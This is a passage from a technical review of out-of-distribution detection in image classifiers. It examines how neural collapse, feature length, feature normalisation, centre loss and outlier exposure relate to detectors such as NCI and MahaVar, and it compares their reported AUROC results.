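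A detector can catch a novel input by measuring how close its feature is to the nearest class, for example with Mahalanobis distance. Neural collapse suggests measuring closeness to the classifier weight vector of the predicted class instead, which takes less computation than using a class mean and a covariance matrix. Neural collapse may also help explain why the features of familiar inputs tend to be longer than those of novel ones.

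### From neural collapse to the NCI score

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, derive a detector called NCI from these two signals. Measured from the global mean, the feature of a training example in class $c$ is the sum of two parts:

$$h-\mu_G = (h-\mu_c) + (\mu_c-\mu_G).$$

NC1 shrinks the first part to zero. NC3 makes the second part parallel to the class's weight vector. Together they give

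$$h-\mu_G \;\to\; \lambda_c\, w_c, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}{\|w_c\|},$$

and under NC2 the factor $\lambda_c$ is the same for every class.

The result holds only after subtracting the global mean. Suppose two classes have means at $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, so that their weight vectors point along $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. A typical feature of the first class has a cosine of about 0.1 with that class's weight vector, because the first coordinate, which both classes share, is much larger than the second. After subtracting $\mu_G = (10, 0)$, the cosine is 1.

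Liu and Qin measure closeness by an angle, because a distance would require an estimate of $\lambda_c$, which is unreliable in a network that has not converged. With $\hat c$ the predicted class, their proximity score is

$$\text{pScore}(x) = \frac{\langle w_{\hat c},\ h(x)-\mu_G\rangle}{\|h(x)-\mu_G\|},$$

the cosine multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Complete collapse makes all weight vectors equally long, so the ranking would then be the same as for the cosine. In a real network the score is more generous to classes with long weight vectors. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with iNaturalist photographs as the novel inputs, pScore had an AUROC of 92.67%, against 90.43% for the plain cosine and 85.78% for a distance to the rescaled weight vector.

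The numerator of pScore differs from the largest logit only by $\langle w_{\hat c},\mu_G\rangle + b_{\hat c}$, which is the same for every class in the collapsed limit. So pScore is roughly the largest logit with the length of the feature divided out. NCI then puts length back as a separate term:

$$\text{NCI}(x) = \text{pScore}(x) + \alpha\,\|h(x)\|_1 .$$

The L1 norm $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which for non-negative features is the total activation. Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ from four powers of ten, using images of random noise as stand-ins for novel inputs.

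Because test features do not collapse, Liu and Qin treat this alignment as a tendency and check it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Familiar test images had a higher average cosine similarity with the weight vector of their predicted class than images of house numbers did. By epoch 50, NCI had an AUROC of 94.44% at telling the two apart, against 91.27% for the softmax baseline.

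### Results and running cost

The table gives AUROCs that Liu and Qin report, averaged over six novel datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The SCALE detector multiplies each feature by a factor computed from its largest activations and then computes the energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.18% | 82.55% | 91.44% | 75.88% |
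| ViM | 91.88% | 84.44% | 93.31% | 75.76% |
| SCALE | 86.01% | 90.28% | 94.09% | 76.71% |
| pScore alone | 90.47% | 84.41% | 93.26% | 78.87% |
| NCI | 90.46% | 88.56% | 93.64% | 80.97% |

NCI is the best of these on only one network, but it is close to the best on the others, while nearest neighbours and SCALE each do badly on at least one. The length term adds about four points on the ResNet-50 but nothing on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin attribute the difference to weaker clustering on ImageNet, which leaves more for length to contribute. Adding the same term to the nearest-neighbour score on the ResNet-50 raised its AUROC from 82.43% to 86.37%, so the benefit isn't specific to pScore.

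Novel inputs that resemble the training data remain difficult to detect. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, NCI had an FPR95 of 84.99%, worse than the softmax baseline's 65.62%. NECO, tested with a different network, also did worse than the baseline on this pair of datasets.

NCI takes little compute because it needs only one stored mean, one dot product and two norms, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the feature dimension. On an ImageNet network, Liu and Qin measured 6.84 milliseconds per image, about the same as the softmax baseline (6.85). ViM and NECO both took 9.55 milliseconds because they multiply each feature by a large projection matrix.

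Kim and Yoon re-ran NCI on three other ImageNet networks and found a smaller advantage. NCI's average AUROC was 85.17%, slightly below ViM's 85.93%. The length term raised the AUROC by 3.6 points on a ResNet-50 but by 0.2 points or less on two transformers. On both CIFAR datasets, tuning set the term's weight to zero.

### Why novel features are often short

Liu and Qin attribute the difference in length to the simplex ETF. Training spreads the class means as far apart as possible in this frame, so familiar features must be long enough to reach their positions in it. Training does not push novel features outwards in the same way.

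This account is incomplete because an ETF does not have a fixed size. Shrinking all features tenfold leaves every cosine unchanged, and NC2 still holds. The length of familiar features depends on the balance between cross-entropy, which rewards larger logits, and weight decay. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) show a network with weight decay whose features get shorter overall during training, while familiar features stay longer than novel ones. The signal therefore does not require features to expand outward.

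The ETF is also centred on the global mean, whereas NCI measures length from the origin. In the earlier example with class means $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, a novel feature at the global mean is at the centre of the frame, but its L1 norm is 1, the same as that of each class mean. The geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why the L1 norm was the best of the three norms Liu and Qin tried.

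*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes a different explanation, that detectors based on logits work by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. During training, individual entries of the feature vector come to respond to patterns that help identify the known classes, such as a wheel or a beak. A novel object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer entries become strongly active, and both the norm of the feature vector and the largest logit are smaller.

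A DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes was tested on all ten. Images of the known classes had about ten feature entries with an activation above 1, and images of the other four classes had about six. This difference could still come from the backgrounds, so a second experiment used photographs with outlined objects. Blurring the object in each photograph changed some entries, which identified them as the ones that respond to the object. Each entry's contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by its weight.

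For the novel image whose largest logit was lowest, they compared these contributions with the averages for familiar images. Entries that respond to the object's presence and have a positive weight accounted for 6.23 of a shortfall of about 7.5. Across all 857 novel images, the same kind of entry produced almost all the variation in the score. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the score was a weak detector here, with an AUROC of 67.1%.

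The hypothesis also implies that training a network to recognise more classes should produce more specific entries, which a novel object is less likely to activate. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 auxiliary classes, and scored both using only the ten original logits. The AUROC for detecting ten held-out classes rose from 75.7% to 88.6% with the auxiliary classes.

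Park and colleagues give a more formal account, in which the L1 norm is the largest logit of a classifier hidden in the network. At any hidden layer, the network's output equals the layer's features multiplied by a matrix that depends on the input. Replacing each entry of this matrix by its sign, $+1$ or $-1$, gives the hidden classifier. For non-negative features, its logit for a class is the sum of the activations that the class weights by $+1$ minus the sum of those it weights by $-1$. If the active features are exactly those weighted by $+1$ for the correct class, that class's logit equals the L1 norm.

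For example, the feature $(3, 0, 1, 0)$ and the signs $(+,-,+,-)$ give a logit of $3 - 0 + 1 - 0 = 4$, which is also the feature's $\ell_1$ norm. The argument for using the norm to detect novelty is weaker. Park and colleagues prove that a novel input has a shorter feature than any familiar one if its hidden logits are small enough, but this condition assumes most of what a detector needs.

Their experiments with altered labels help to distinguish between the explanations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, with random binary labels, with a separate label for every image, and with one label for all images. Feature length separated the training images from novel ones in every case except the single label. But with random labels, or a separate label for each image, it did not separate familiar test images from novel ones.

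Zhu and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks collapse on random labels too, so collapse of the training features probably does not give familiar test images long feature vectors. The length of these vectors seems to depend on whether the patterns the network learned also occur in new images of the same classes. This fits the familiarity hypothesis better than the ETF account.

### When length misleads

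If feature length reflects how much familiar content an input has, some familiar inputs should have short features and some novel inputs long ones. Dietterich and Guyer tested the familiar case with their blurred photographs, which roughly imitate mostly hidden objects. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC against novel ones from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. They also expect a novel object next to a familiar one to go undetected, because the familiar object activates the usual entries. Running an object detector first and scoring each object separately might avoid this.

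Novel classes that closely resemble known ones cause the opposite error. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it a "familiarity trap" when a network confidently mistakes such a class for a familiar one. The same effect appears in Dietterich and Guyer's data, where the least novel-looking of 857 novel images activated the familiar entries more strongly than the average familiar image did.

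The plain norm can also fail for a whole network. Park and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. The L1 norm had an AUROC of 57.99% and an FPR95 of 95.22%, which is close to guessing. They argue that the norm doesn't account for the entries that are inactive for a familiar image. The features $(3,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ both have an L1 norm of 4, but only two entries of the first are active. Dividing the norm by the number of active entries gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

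This corrected norm, called NAN (negative-aware norm), had an AUROC of 92.32% on the same network. The result fits Dietterich and Guyer's counts, in which novel images had fewer strong activations but not fewer weak ones. The plain L1 norm's failure may be specific to the training loss. On a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, Liu and Qin measured 78.91% for the plain L1 norm, though with different novel datasets.

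NAN did worse than nearest neighbours on textures, with an AUROC of 88.09% against 94.24%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the fact that classifiers can be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. The choice of layer may also matter. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023) found in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the norm at a block other than the last can be a better indicator of novelty.

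Kim and Yoon's ImageNet results show how much the usefulness of feature length varies between networks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five datasets of novel inputs. Energy and SCALE depend on feature length, but pScore does not.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 81.61% | 79.61% | 81.04% |
| Energy | 84.11% | 64.27% | 72.44% |
| SCALE | 90.42% | 63.57% | 68.64% |
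| pScore alone | 84.54% | 84.39% | 82.72% |

SCALE is the best of these on the ResNet-50 and the worst on both transformers. Architecture only partly explains this, because SCALE reached 94.09% on Liu and Qin's ViT-B/16 and 68.64% on Kim and Yoon's ViT-B, which has the same design. The two groups used different trained weights and tuned the detector separately. Anyone relying on feature length therefore has to test it on their particular network.

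### MahaVar: distances to every class

Kim and Yoon's own detector, MahaVar, discards length and uses the distances to all the class means, whereas the standard Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest one. Kim and Yoon found that a familiar image had one small distance and many large, similar ones. The smallest distance stood out less for a novel image, so the distances varied less across classes.

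Complete collapse makes this pattern exact. A familiar feature is then at distance 0 from its own class mean and, because the means form a simplex ETF, at the same distance $K$ from each of the others. The $C$ squared distances are one 0 and $C-1$ copies of $K^2$, with mean $(C-1)K^2/C$ and variance

$$\operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[\|h-\mu_c\|^2\right] = \frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

With ten classes and $K^2 = 2$, the variance is 0.36. A novel feature at the same distance from every class mean has a variance of 0.

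The score adds this variance to the usual one:

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[d_c(x)\right],$$

where $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed after rescaling every feature to length one. The rescaling comes from an earlier method, Mahalanobis++.

Kim and Yoon's proofs also show how the variance relates to the class subspace. Suppose that features are centred and have length one, the class means form an exact ETF with lengths $R$, and ordinary distance replaces the Mahalanobis distance. The variance is then

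$$\frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the feature's squared length that lies in the class subspace. This is the square of the share that NuSA and NECO measure, so in the ideal case the variance term adds a directional signal to a distance.

The three arrows from the start of this section, each taken to have length one, show why the variance of the squared distances is not enough by itself to detect novelty. A collapsed familiar feature has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 from the arrowheads. A novel feature of length one, pointing midway between two arrows, has squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Both sets have a variance of 2, but the smallest distance is 0 for the familiar feature and 1 for the novel one.

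The variance of the squared distances to the class means helps separate familiar from novel features when their smallest distances are equal. Suppose that a familiar test feature strays 30 degrees from its class mean within the plane of the means, and a novel feature strays 30 degrees out of the plane. Both have a smallest squared distance of 0.27, but the variance is 2 for the familiar feature and 1.5 for the novel one. This matches the ablation on ImageNet, in which the variance alone had an AUROC of 59.91%, but adding it to the normalised Mahalanobis score raised that score's AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%.

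One of Kim and Yoon's theorems guarantees a higher variance for familiar inputs if the novel feature is nearly orthogonal to every class mean. Under complete collapse with means of length one, its cosine with each mean must be below $1/\sqrt{C-1}$ in absolute value. For ten classes the limit is 0.33, which many inputs could plausibly meet. For a thousand classes it is 0.032, and even a random direction in 2,048 dimensions would usually exceed that for some class. A corollary drops this condition but assumes that familiar features lie entirely in the class subspace, which Kim and Yoon call an idealised limit. They observed a weaker result, that familiar features had a larger average $\rho$ than novel ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes.

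The table gives their average AUROCs. The second column is the number of feature dimensions divided by the number of classes.

| Familiar data, network | Dimensions per class | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51 | 88.12% | 90.80% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5.1 | 66.85% | 82.75% | 83.80% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.05 | 66.54% | 87.05% | 88.24% |
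| ImageNet, Swin-B | 1.02 | 87.08% | 88.29% | 89.49% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.77 | 87.10% | 87.90% | 88.20% |

Rescaling features to length one accounts for most of the improvement, especially on CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-50, where the original score was poor. Feature length can therefore be useful as a separate signal but harmful as part of a distance. The variance term adds 0.3 to 1.2 points. MahaVar had the highest average of the methods tested on CIFAR-100, Swin-B and ViT-B, but nearest neighbours did better on CIFAR-10 (91.81%) and SCALE did better on the ResNet-50 (90.42%). Kim and Yoon tuned $\alpha$ on validation images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply some of the test images, so the chosen value may suit the benchmark better than unknown inputs.

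Incomplete collapse weakens the variance signal. If every familiar feature lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its class mean, the variance is at least $(1-\epsilon/R)^2$ times its collapsed value. With $\epsilon = 0.3R$, this lower bound is 49% of the collapsed value. Since $\epsilon$ must cover the familiar feature farthest from its class mean, a few outliers can make the bound nearly useless, even if most features lie close to their class means.

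Having too few feature dimensions has a similar effect. On ViT-B, where the class means cannot form a complete ETF, the familiar and novel variances overlapped more. Kim and Yoon suggest using the variance term when there are at least about as many dimensions as classes. Their ImageNet results fit this rule, with gains of about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B and 0.3 on ViT-B. But the gain on CIFAR-10 was also only 0.3 points, despite 51 dimensions per class and much stronger clustering than on ImageNet. So having enough dimensions for an ETF may be necessary for a large gain but is not sufficient.

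## Strengthening collapse during training: feature normalisation and centre loss

NuSA, NECO, NCI and MahaVar are applied to a network that has already been trained, with whatever degree of collapse it has. If tight classes help a detector, training the network to make its classes tighter may improve detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rescaled every feature to length one during training, which gave faster collapse and better detection. But when Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added centre loss, a penalty that pulls each feature towards the centre of its class, detection got slightly worse.

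### How normalisation changes training

The normalisation is one line of code between the feature extractor and the last layer:

$$\tilde h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\max(\|h(x)\|_2,\ \epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last layer then computes its logits from $\tilde h$ instead of $h$. An early draft of the paper used the name "L2 regularization", but the step adds no penalty to the loss and has nothing to do with weight decay, which often goes by the same name.

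An ordinary network can make a prediction more confident by rotating the feature towards its class's weight vector or by lengthening the feature. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 5 pointing in opposite directions. A feature of length 2 at 60 degrees from its own class's weight vector has a margin of $2 \times 5 \times 2 \times \cos 60° = 10$ between the two logits, the same as a perfectly aligned feature of length 1. Normalising features to length 1 reduces the first feature's margin to 5, and the network can then increase it only by rotating the feature or lengthening the weights. Training therefore puts more pressure on the angles, which are most of what NC2 and NC3 describe.

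Haas and colleagues also argue that normalisation gives the class means equal lengths from the start of training, which is one half of NC2. But normalisation only equalises the lengths of individual features, so class means can still differ in length while some classes are tighter than others. For example, the mean of two identical unit vectors has length 1, while the mean of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has length 0.71.

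### Faster collapse and steadier detection

In the review draft of *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Haas and colleagues added feature normalisation to the recipe of Mukhoti and colleagues, which uses spectral normalisation during training and Gaussian feature density as the score. They used CIFAR-10 for the familiar images and pictures of house numbers for the novel ones. They trained ResNet-18 for 60 epochs and ResNet-50 for 100, which is 17% and 29% of the original recipe's 350, and repeated every setting with 15 different sets of random starting weights.

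Collapse came much sooner with feature normalisation. After 60 epochs, nearly every collapse metric was lower in the normalised ResNet-18s than in ordinary ones trained for 350 epochs. When both kinds were trained for 60 epochs, most metrics were about ten times lower with normalisation.

Normalisation had a modest effect on average detection, and its main benefit was shorter training. The normalised ResNet-18s had a higher mean AUROC than the 350-epoch baseline, but their accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. The normalised ResNet-50s had higher accuracy than their baseline, but their mean AUROC was one point lower.

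The gain was clearer for the worst networks. The lowest AUROC among the 15 networks rose by 4.7 points for ResNet-18 and by 2.4 points for ResNet-50. This matters because someone who trains a single network and has no novel inputs to test it on cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

Haas and colleagues then asked whether collapse caused the improvement. They followed the 15 ordinary ResNet-18s through 350 epochs and recorded, every tenth epoch, the AUROC and how far the angles between class means were from those of a simplex. The correlation over the whole run was −0.894, so detection improved as the angles approached those of the simplex. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, so this correlation is little evidence of cause. The correlation disappeared between epochs 150 and 350. Detection could even get worse as collapse continued, though the lowest scores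 among the networks tended to rise.

### Training on the collapse metrics themselves

A more direct test is to use collapse as the training objective. All the usual metrics except the one for NC4 are differentiable, so Haas and colleagues added them up to form a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NC}} = \text{NC1} + \text{EN}_{\text{means}} + \text{EN}_{\text{weights}} + \text{EA}_{\text{means}} + \text{EA}_{\text{weights}} + \text{NC3}.$$

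The EN terms measure how much the lengths of the class means and of the weight vectors vary, using the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. The EA terms measure how far the pairwise cosines are from $-1/(C-1)$. Every term is zero at complete collapse.

They took the 15 ordinary ResNet-18s at epoch 50, when accuracy and AUROC had roughly levelled off, and trained two copies of each for 20 more epochs. One copy used only the collapse loss, while the control kept the cross-entropy loss. Both switched to a learning rate ten times lower than the initial one, because Haas and colleagues had seen that such a drop raises AUROC by itself.

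After two epochs, AUROC had risen by 3.8 points on average in the copies trained on collapse and by 0.8 points in the controls. The controls' best average gain over all 20 epochs was 1.7 points. But nearly all the copies trained on collapse peaked within about seven epochs and then got worse. No collapse metric, alone or added to the others, correlated directly with AUROC.

This experiment is much better evidence than the correlation, because detection improved in the copies trained on collapse while their cross-entropy and accuracy stayed fairly stable. It suggests that a moderate increase in collapse can itself help. However, the only novel inputs were house numbers, which are very different from CIFAR-10 images, so the result may not hold for novel images that resemble the familiar ones. The six terms acted together, so the experiment doesn't show which property of collapse helped. The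 copies trained on collapse also used batches of 2,048 images, while the standard batch size in the other runs was 1,024. The later decline is consistent with collapse eventually removing details that a detector needs, but Haas and colleagues did not test this, and they describe the mechanism as unclear.

They also write in the abstract of the published paper that they do not suggest collapse is the only mechanism behind networks' behaviour on novel inputs, or a full explanation of it.

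In the 2023 paper, normalisation strengthened collapse and improved detection. The collapse loss also improved detection at first, but detection declined after several epochs of training on it. That decline is the paper's only evidence that collapse harms detection, and citing the paper for that conclusion misreads it. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that collapsed networks detect novel inputs better, and *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also cites it in favour of collapse.

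### Feature length escapes collapse

The claim that collapse is harmful fits the group's next paper better. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023; journal version January 2024) changed both the detector and the explanation. Its method still normalised features during training, but not at test time, when it used the length of the raw feature, $\|h(x)\|_2$, as the score.

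Their argument starts from a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss by Graf and colleagues. If no feature is longer than $\rho$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \;\ge\; \log\!\left(1+(C-1)\exp\!\left(-\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{C}}{C-1}\,\|W\|_F\right)\right).$$

The loss reaches this bound only at complete collapse, where all class vectors have the same length. Ordinary training therefore pushes all training features towards the same length, so that a feature's length contains no information about the individual image. Haas and colleagues conjecture that a network achieves this by producing features of similar length for any input, even a novel one.

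To check this, they compared the feature lengths of CIFAR-10 test images, images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels, and Gaussian noise. In ordinary ResNet-18s trained for 350 epochs, the average lengths were roughly equal and varied little within each kind of input. In normalised ResNet-18s trained for 60 epochs, the CIFAR-10 features were much longer than the others and their lengths varied more.

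Normalisation removes the pressure towards equal lengths because the last layer never receives the length. It also makes features grow. Multiplying $h$ by a constant does not change $\tilde h$ or the loss, so the loss has zero slope in the direction of $h$, and its gradient is perpendicular to $h$:

$$\Big\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\ h\Big\rangle = 0 .$$

A perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. A feature of length 10 that takes a perpendicular step of length 1 has a new length of $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, and after 20 such steps its length is $\sqrt{120} \approx 10.95$. Without weight decay, this growth would continue indefinitely. Features that training has moved a lot should therefore end up long. This is only a tendency, because gradient descent changes the weights rather than the features, and an update computed from one batch also moves the features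 of every other image.

Haas and colleagues tested the prediction by sorting CIFAR-10 training images into four groups by their final feature length and adding up how much the features had changed from one epoch to the next. In the normalised network, the longest features had changed the most. In ordinary networks trained for 350 epochs, the four groups had changed by about the same amount. The test is partly circular, because the same percentage change moves a long feature further than a short one. Haas and colleagues speculate that patterns common to many images get weight updates more often, so images with those patterns get longer features. This idea is close to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis.

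Normalisation can both increase collapse, as one paper claims, and keep information that collapse would remove, as the other claims, because normalised training collapses the directions of the features but leaves their lengths free. Suppose the cats in a training set have raw features 10 and 30 on a line, and the dogs have −10 and −30. Normalisation maps every cat to 1 and every dog to −1, so the NC1 metric is 0. The raw features have a within-class variance of 100 and a between-class variance of 400, which gives an NC1 of 0.125. The last layer therefore uses completely collapsed features, while the detector uses a length that still varies by a factor of three within each class.

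The table gives the AUROC of feature length as a score, with and without normalisation during training.

| Familiar data, network | Novel data | Ordinary training | Normalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | House numbers | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | House numbers | 83.0% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 77.1% |
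| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 93.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | House numbers | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 63.5% | 62.0% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the ordinary networks trained for 350 epochs and the normalised ones for 60 or 150, so the ordinary networks had the advantage of longer training. The CIFAR-10 results also varied little across 15 normalised ResNet-18s, with AUROC ranging from 96.3% to 98.6% on house numbers and from 88.2% to 89.4% on CIFAR-100.

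The gains are smaller for novel images that resemble the familiar ones. On the Tiny ImageNet network, normalisation did not help with CIFAR-100 images, and the network's accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%. The gains are also partly due to a weak baseline, since feature length is a poor score on ordinary networks. However, the benefit of normalised training does not depend on using length as the score. Maximum softmax on the normalised ResNet-18s did nearly as well, with 96.8% on house numbers and 88.7% on CIFAR-100, after Haas and colleagues scaled the features down by a factor they tuned on test data.

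One of Haas and colleagues' results doesn't fit this explanation. If the pressure towards equal lengths destroys the signal in ordinary networks, feature length should become a worse score as collapse proceeds. They note that much more collapse happens between epochs 60 and 350, yet over that period the AUROC of feature length in ordinary ResNet-18s rose from 65.6% to 77.8% on house numbers and from 77.1% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy also rose, from 89.8% to 93.7%, so better features may have outweighed any loss from collapse. The comparison at least shows that collapse is not the main influence on this score during ordinary training.

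In the follow-up, Haas and colleagues state that their method doesn't need collapse to work and that the link they drew in their previous paper is unclear. The evidence that normalisation works as a training method is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works because of collapse.

Normalising the logits instead of the features has a similar effect on detection. LogitNorm divides the vector of logits by its length inside the loss. In the follow-up's comparison, it reached an AUROC of 97.1% on house numbers and 91.0% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, doing better than feature length on CIFAR-100, the near dataset. But *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports that LogitNorm causes a form of feature collapse, and adds a term to the loss that takes distances between features into account. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution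 Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes one of the methods that collapse some layers and not others, and places normalisation inside a projector with frozen weights.

### Centre loss

Centre loss tightens classes by penalising spread directly. Up to a constant factor, the training loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\|h(x)-c_y\|^2,$$

where $c_y$ is the centre of the class, which is updated during training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. Unlike normalisation, this penalty applies to differences in length within a class as well as to differences in direction. A cat with a feature of length 30 and a cat with a feature of length 10 both have to move towards the same point, even if they point the same way.

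Ray tested centre loss in GOEN, a detector for CIFAR-10 with three stages.

1. Train a ResNet-18 that combines features from an early and a late stage of the network into one vector of 512 numbers.
2. Rescale the training features to length one, and compute the class means and the shared covariance for a Mahalanobis distance.
3. Train a small network, the calibration head, to turn three numbers into a novelty score. The numbers are the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance, the highest cosine similarity with a class mean, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

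Ray originally included centre loss with $\alpha = 0.01$, expecting tighter classes to help. The loss did tighten the classes, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5. But removing it improved detection, and Ray then left it out of the final method. The table gives accuracy and AUROC for the variants. The CIFAR-100 images come from 50 classes that Ray chose because they have no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10.

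| Variant | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 93.40% | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Without centre loss | 93.11% | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100.00% | 94.83% |
| Centre loss, late features only | 93.51% | 89.88% | 89.67% | 98.57% | 92.70% |
| Centre loss, head trained on noise only | 93.52% | 92.22% | 89.14% | 99.97% | 93.77% |

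The difference of 1.17 points comes from one run of each variant with the same random seed. Ray also trained the version with centre loss on five seeds, and its AUROC averaged 93.37% with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the version without centre loss varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as the reported effect. The run without centre loss scored higher than all five runs with it (the best reached 94.48%), but if centre loss made no difference, this would still happen one time in six.

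The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing than the average. Over the five seeds with centre loss, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 89.30% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the 90.79% without centre loss is well outside the normal variation between seeds. Most of the variation in the average comes from the noise images, where the standard deviation was 2.13 points. A second seed without centre loss would still be stronger evidence than this comparison. Ray reports a gain of 2.9 points on CIFAR-100, but the table gives 1.24.

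Another reason to give CIFAR-100 more weight is that it is the only test using a kind of novel input on which the calibration head was not trained. Ray trained the head on familiar images together with 5,000 house-number images and 2,000 noise images, then tested it on CIFAR-100, other house numbers and other noise. No test image appeared in training, but two of the three kinds of novel input did.

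Ray claims that training on house numbers is essential to detecting them, and that without it AUROC on house numbers falls from 91.63% to 89.14%. In the table, 89.14% is the CIFAR-100 result, and AUROC on house numbers rises to 92.22%. Leaving house numbers out of training therefore did no harm in this run, and the average changed by 0.11 points, far less than the variation between seeds.

Ray's comparison with other detectors is weaker still. GOEN without centre loss beat the nearest-neighbour detector by 5.2 points on average (94.83% against 89.67%), but the nearest-neighbour detector used a network with only 87.06% accuracy and no novel images during training.

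Ray offers two explanations for the harm, and neither has direct support. The first is that centre loss narrows the gaps between classes, which leaves less room for novel inputs to stand out. But the spread ratio tripled, so the gaps widened relative to the classes. The second is that very tight classes make the covariance matrix hard to invert. Ray limits this problem by adding 0.00001 to each variance, but the constant hides small deviations in directions with less variance than that, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. For unit-length features with 512 dimensions, the average variance per direction falls to 0.00001 when the total within-class variance is about 0.005. The spread ratio was 7.5, so the classes were probably not that tight on average, though they may have been in some directions.

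GOEN computes its logits and training loss from the raw features and rescales the features only afterwards, so normalisation cannot have affected how the network collapsed, although Ray also describes GOEN as benefiting from the early collapse that feature normalisation causes. Normalisation plays the role in GOEN that Müller and Hein describe in *Mahalanobis++*. They found that feature lengths vary widely in many networks, which violates the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis distance, and that rescaling features to length one mitigates the problem without retraining.

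The explanation given by Haas and colleagues can account for at most part of Ray's result. Centre loss makes feature lengths within a class more alike, which would hurt a detector that scores inputs by feature length. But GOEN discards length before computing the distance and the cosine, so only the entropy still depends on it. If centre loss does harm GOEN, most of the damage must come from its effect on feature directions.

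## Training methods that keep novel inputs apart

Feature normalisation and centre loss act on familiar training images, and neither has a term for images from unknown classes. To control where the network places novel inputs, researchers have to give it some substitute for them during training. In *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yingwen Wu and colleagues used a large collection of unrelated photographs. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues mixed the features of familiar images. Yang, Kar and colleagues used a second network pretrained on many kinds of image.

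### Feature separation with real outliers

Wu and colleagues built on outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. The network trains on its labelled images and also on auxiliary outliers, which are images from outside its classes. The loss for an outlier $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\log p(c\mid x),$$

which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 2.30, while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 4.15.

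This loss constrains only the outputs. Wu and colleagues plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 network after outlier exposure and found that images of house numbers had moved away from the familiar images but still lay in almost the same subspace. The network hardly used the other directions of feature space.

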